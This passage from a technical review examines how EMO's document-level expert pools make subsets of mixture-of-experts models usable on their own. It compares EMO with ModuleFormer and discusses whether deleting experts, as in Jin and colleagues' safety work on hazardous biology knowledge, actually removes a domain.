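| 64 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 9.5 | 16.6 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 36.1 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 2.9 | 6.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that EMO loses about 1 point when it keeps a quarter of its experts and 3 points when it keeps an eighth, while the standard model loses about 10 and 15. These losses are larger than they look, because guessing gives 25% on MMLU and the full EMO model scores only 18 points above that. With 16 experts, EMO keeps 84% of this margin, while the standard model does no better than guessing.

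Even after fine-tuning on the domain, the standard model with 16 experts reached only 26.8% on MMLU, while EMO reached 40.1%. On GSM8K, fine-tuning raised EMO's score to 28.3% with 16 experts and 27.8% with all of them.

The models' written answers suggest that removing experts can damage the standard model's ability to write coherently, as well as its knowledge of a subject. When cut to 8 experts per layer, it answered a problem about two friends' hours of sleep by repeating "2005". EMO, cut to the same size, worked through the problem and got it right. EMO got two other problems wrong, but it answered them in coherent sentences.

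EMO's subsets also did better than small models trained from scratch. After 130 billion tokens of training and some fine-tuning, 32 experts from EMO scored 38.5% on MMLU, against 37.1% for a standard model built with 32 experts. Eight experts from EMO scored 34.5%, against 33.2% for a dense model of that size. Sarkar and colleagues had found the opposite when they pruned ordinary MoE models, so the pools seem to improve how well a subset works alone.

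### Are the kept experts specific to their domain?

A single question with five worked examples was enough to choose a subset of experts about as good as one chosen with the full set of questions. Replacing router probabilities with EASY-EP, the method Dong and colleagues used on DeepSeek-R1, to rank the experts made little difference to EMO. In the standard model, EASY-EP did better than router probabilities when many experts remained, but scores still fell steeply when few did. As more experts were removed, random subsets soon scored no better than guessing.

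The random subsets show that it matters which experts remain, but not that health and law need different ones. Wang and colleagues report each subset's score only on the domain it was chosen for. All the domains in MMLU and MMLU-Pro use multiple-choice questions, so one set of experts good at answering those might have worked for every domain. The format of the calibration data does have an effect, since experts chosen with worked examples in the prompt sometimes did better than those chosen without them, even when the test questions came without examples.

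A failure on mixed questions counts against this explanation. MMLU and MMLU-Pro each have an "other" category for questions that fit nowhere else. On these questions, subsets of 32 and 8 experts from EMO did worse than the small models trained from scratch, although they had done better on specific domains. General exam experts should have handled the mixed questions too. Wang and colleagues leave this category out of their averages because it isn't a specific domain. Testing the health subset on law and the law subset on health would be more convincing, and it would need no new training because both models and the evaluation code are public.

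### From prepositions to politics

To find out how the experts group, Wang and colleagues recorded the router's probabilities for the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 training documents. They grouped tokens with similar probabilities into 32 clusters and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describe each cluster.

The standard model's clusters had descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles", while EMO's included "health, medical & wellness", "news reporting" and "US politics & elections". According to the announcement, almost every token of a health article would go to EMO's health cluster. In the standard model, the same article shares its top cluster with any text that uses words like "the" or "your".

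Tokens from the same document stay together in EMO partly because training makes them share a pool of experts. Different documents about health also end up in the same cluster, which is more informative because nothing in the training required it. Not all the clusters correspond to subjects, though. One holds news reporting, which is a kind of writing, and another holds reviews of films, music, television and books. A news report about a vaccine could therefore belong in either the news cluster or the health cluster.

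The paper implies that its standard model was trained with load balanced over a large batch, which *Demons in the Detail* found lets domain preferences form. Yet the model's most visible clusters were groups of words. If the model was balanced that way, wider balancing may allow domain groups to form but do little to produce them.

A second analysis compared whole domains using WebOrganizer, a collection of web pages sorted into 24 topics. Wang and colleagues averaged the router's activity over each topic's documents and computed the cosine similarity between topics. (The paper gives the sample as 20 million documents, but the code's documentation gives about 20 million tokens.) In the standard model, the similarity was above 0.6 for most pairs of topics. In EMO, topics were much easier to tell apart, with similarities below 0.4, and related topics used more similar experts than unrelated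 ones.

Both models process the same kinds of text, so vocabulary can't explain the difference between them. The pools must have changed how the router uses its input.

In both models, the early layers separate topics only weakly and the later layers do so more clearly, which fits the earlier evidence that context influences routing more after the first layers. In EMO, the first tokens of all documents also form a separate cluster, where the router has no context yet. In most cases, the routing switches at the second token to a pattern that often lasts for the rest of the document.

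### Adding the pools late in training

Wang and colleagues also took the standard model after its trillion tokens of ordinary training and introduced the pools for the final 50 billion tokens, about 5% of the total. With 32 experts kept, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 30.8% for the standard model and 41.4% for EMO. With 16 experts kept, it scored 35.4%, compared with 24.6% for the standard model and 39.9% for EMO.

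They conclude that it is better to use the pools from the start. But the late version closed 70% to 75% of the gap between the standard model and EMO at these sizes, and with all its experts it scored 13.0% on GSM8K, a point above EMO. This is promising for engineers who already have a trained model. It also limits the claim by Xue and colleagues that routing settles early, since a fairly short period of different training changed which experts can work together.

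### ModuleFormer

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had already tried to produce separable groups of experts without labels. Their model has 32 feed-forward experts per layer and also divides its attention heads into experts. In place of the usual balancing loss, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = H(m \mid x) - H(m)$$

Here $H(m)$ is the entropy of expert use over the whole batch, which is high when all experts are used equally. $H(m \mid x)$ is the average entropy of the router's choice for a single token, which is low when the router gives one expert nearly all the probability. With two experts, a router that sends half the tokens to each expert with probability 1 has a loss of 0 − 0.69 = −0.69. A router that gives both experts a probability of one half for every token has a loss of 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.

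Nothing in this loss links tokens from the same document. With two experts, a router could minimize it by sending all punctuation to one and all words to the other, provided each made up half the text. Shen and colleagues found that expert use differed more between domains of the Pile with this loss than with the balancing loss from *ST-MoE*, but they didn't hold vocabulary constant.

For their keep test, they fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of Python code, with an added loss that favored using fewer experts. They could then remove 40% to 50% of the parameters without lowering the model's score on HumanEval, a test of Python coding. About half the modules had become nearly idle, running less than 0.3% as often as the busiest ones. That much fine-tuning could have created this concentration, so the test provides little evidence about groups formed in the original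 training. They compared the pruned model with models that had lost whole layers, not with a standard MoE model pruned in the same way.

When Wang and colleagues reproduced ModuleFormer, it did no better than a standard MoE model and deteriorated badly with fewer than 40% of its experts. Routing each token more decisively apparently doesn't give a domain a small set of experts that can work alone. EMO's rule addresses this by restricting each document to a limited pool of experts during training.

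### Would deleting a group remove its domain?

Wang and colleagues suggest several future uses that depend on removing experts. An app for children could leave out the experts associated with gambling or adult content, and a developer could make biomedical knowledge available only to some users. They report no delete test in the paper or its appendices. The evaluation scripts they released only keep a domain's experts and never remove them from an otherwise complete model. No delete test of EMO appears to have been published since.

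Routing clusters can't replace a delete test. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested an ordinary model with 8 of 128 experts active, and recorded its predictions about groups of experts before removing any. The routing weight a group received did not predict how much the model depended on that group, or whether removing it would damage one ability and spare others. EMO's training might have made routing a better predictor, but only a delete test could show that.

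Some biomedical knowledge would probably survive the deletion of routed experts, because every biomedical document in EMO's training also updates the attention layers, the embedding table and the shared expert, which all remain. GRAM, unlike EMO, limits such updates by letting only some of the sensitive text update its core. Roland and colleagues note that letting more of that text update the core would make the model better in the domain but leave the ability less confined to its module.

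A version of EMO built for expert removal could probably omit the shared expert. Wang and colleagues say the shared expert improves performance, but in their trials with fixed pools it raised the MMLU score only for the full model, from 31.9% to 33.6%. With 8 to 64 experts kept, the model without a shared expert scored slightly higher, and after fine-tuning the difference nearly vanished. Even without a shared expert, attention would still learn from every document.

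Knowledge could also survive in other routed experts. A medical document with a pool of 100 experts trains far more than the 16 that suffice for medical questions, and a news report about a vaccine may train the news experts. Varying the pool size improves results on the keep test but may well worsen them on the delete test. Wang and colleagues may have run into the same problem when they updated EMO by fine-tuning a subset of 32 experts and putting it back into the full model. The full model improved but didn't perform as well as the subset on its own, possibly because the router still sent some of the domain's tokens to other experts.

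In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much can remain, using models they trained specifically for expert removal. They added 8 new experts to each layer of three existing MoE models, each initialized as a copy of an expert that the router favoured for hazardous text. During further training, hazardous text updated only the new experts and general text only the old ones, while extra losses steered each kind of text to its own experts. Attention and the shared experts stayed frozen.

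In Intern-S2, one of the three models, deleting the new experts lowered the score on the biology part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, from 79.4% to 64.3%, while MMLU fell by about one point. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts left the WMDP score at 78.9%, but this is a weak control because those experts processed much less of the hazardous text. The removal was fairly selective, but the model kept nearly three quarters of its WMDP margin above random guessing. Jin and colleagues attribute the remaining performance to the old experts and to parts such as attention and the shared expert. They had to apply RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response, to bring the score down to 29.6%.

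Their method also seems to make the removal lasting. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, Qwen3.5, another of the models, scored 42.8% on the biology test with their method, compared with 78.3% with RMU alone. But Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their version with the new experts in place and deleted those experts afterwards. Someone who downloaded the public model would fine-tune it without them, and the knowledge might then return in the remaining parts.
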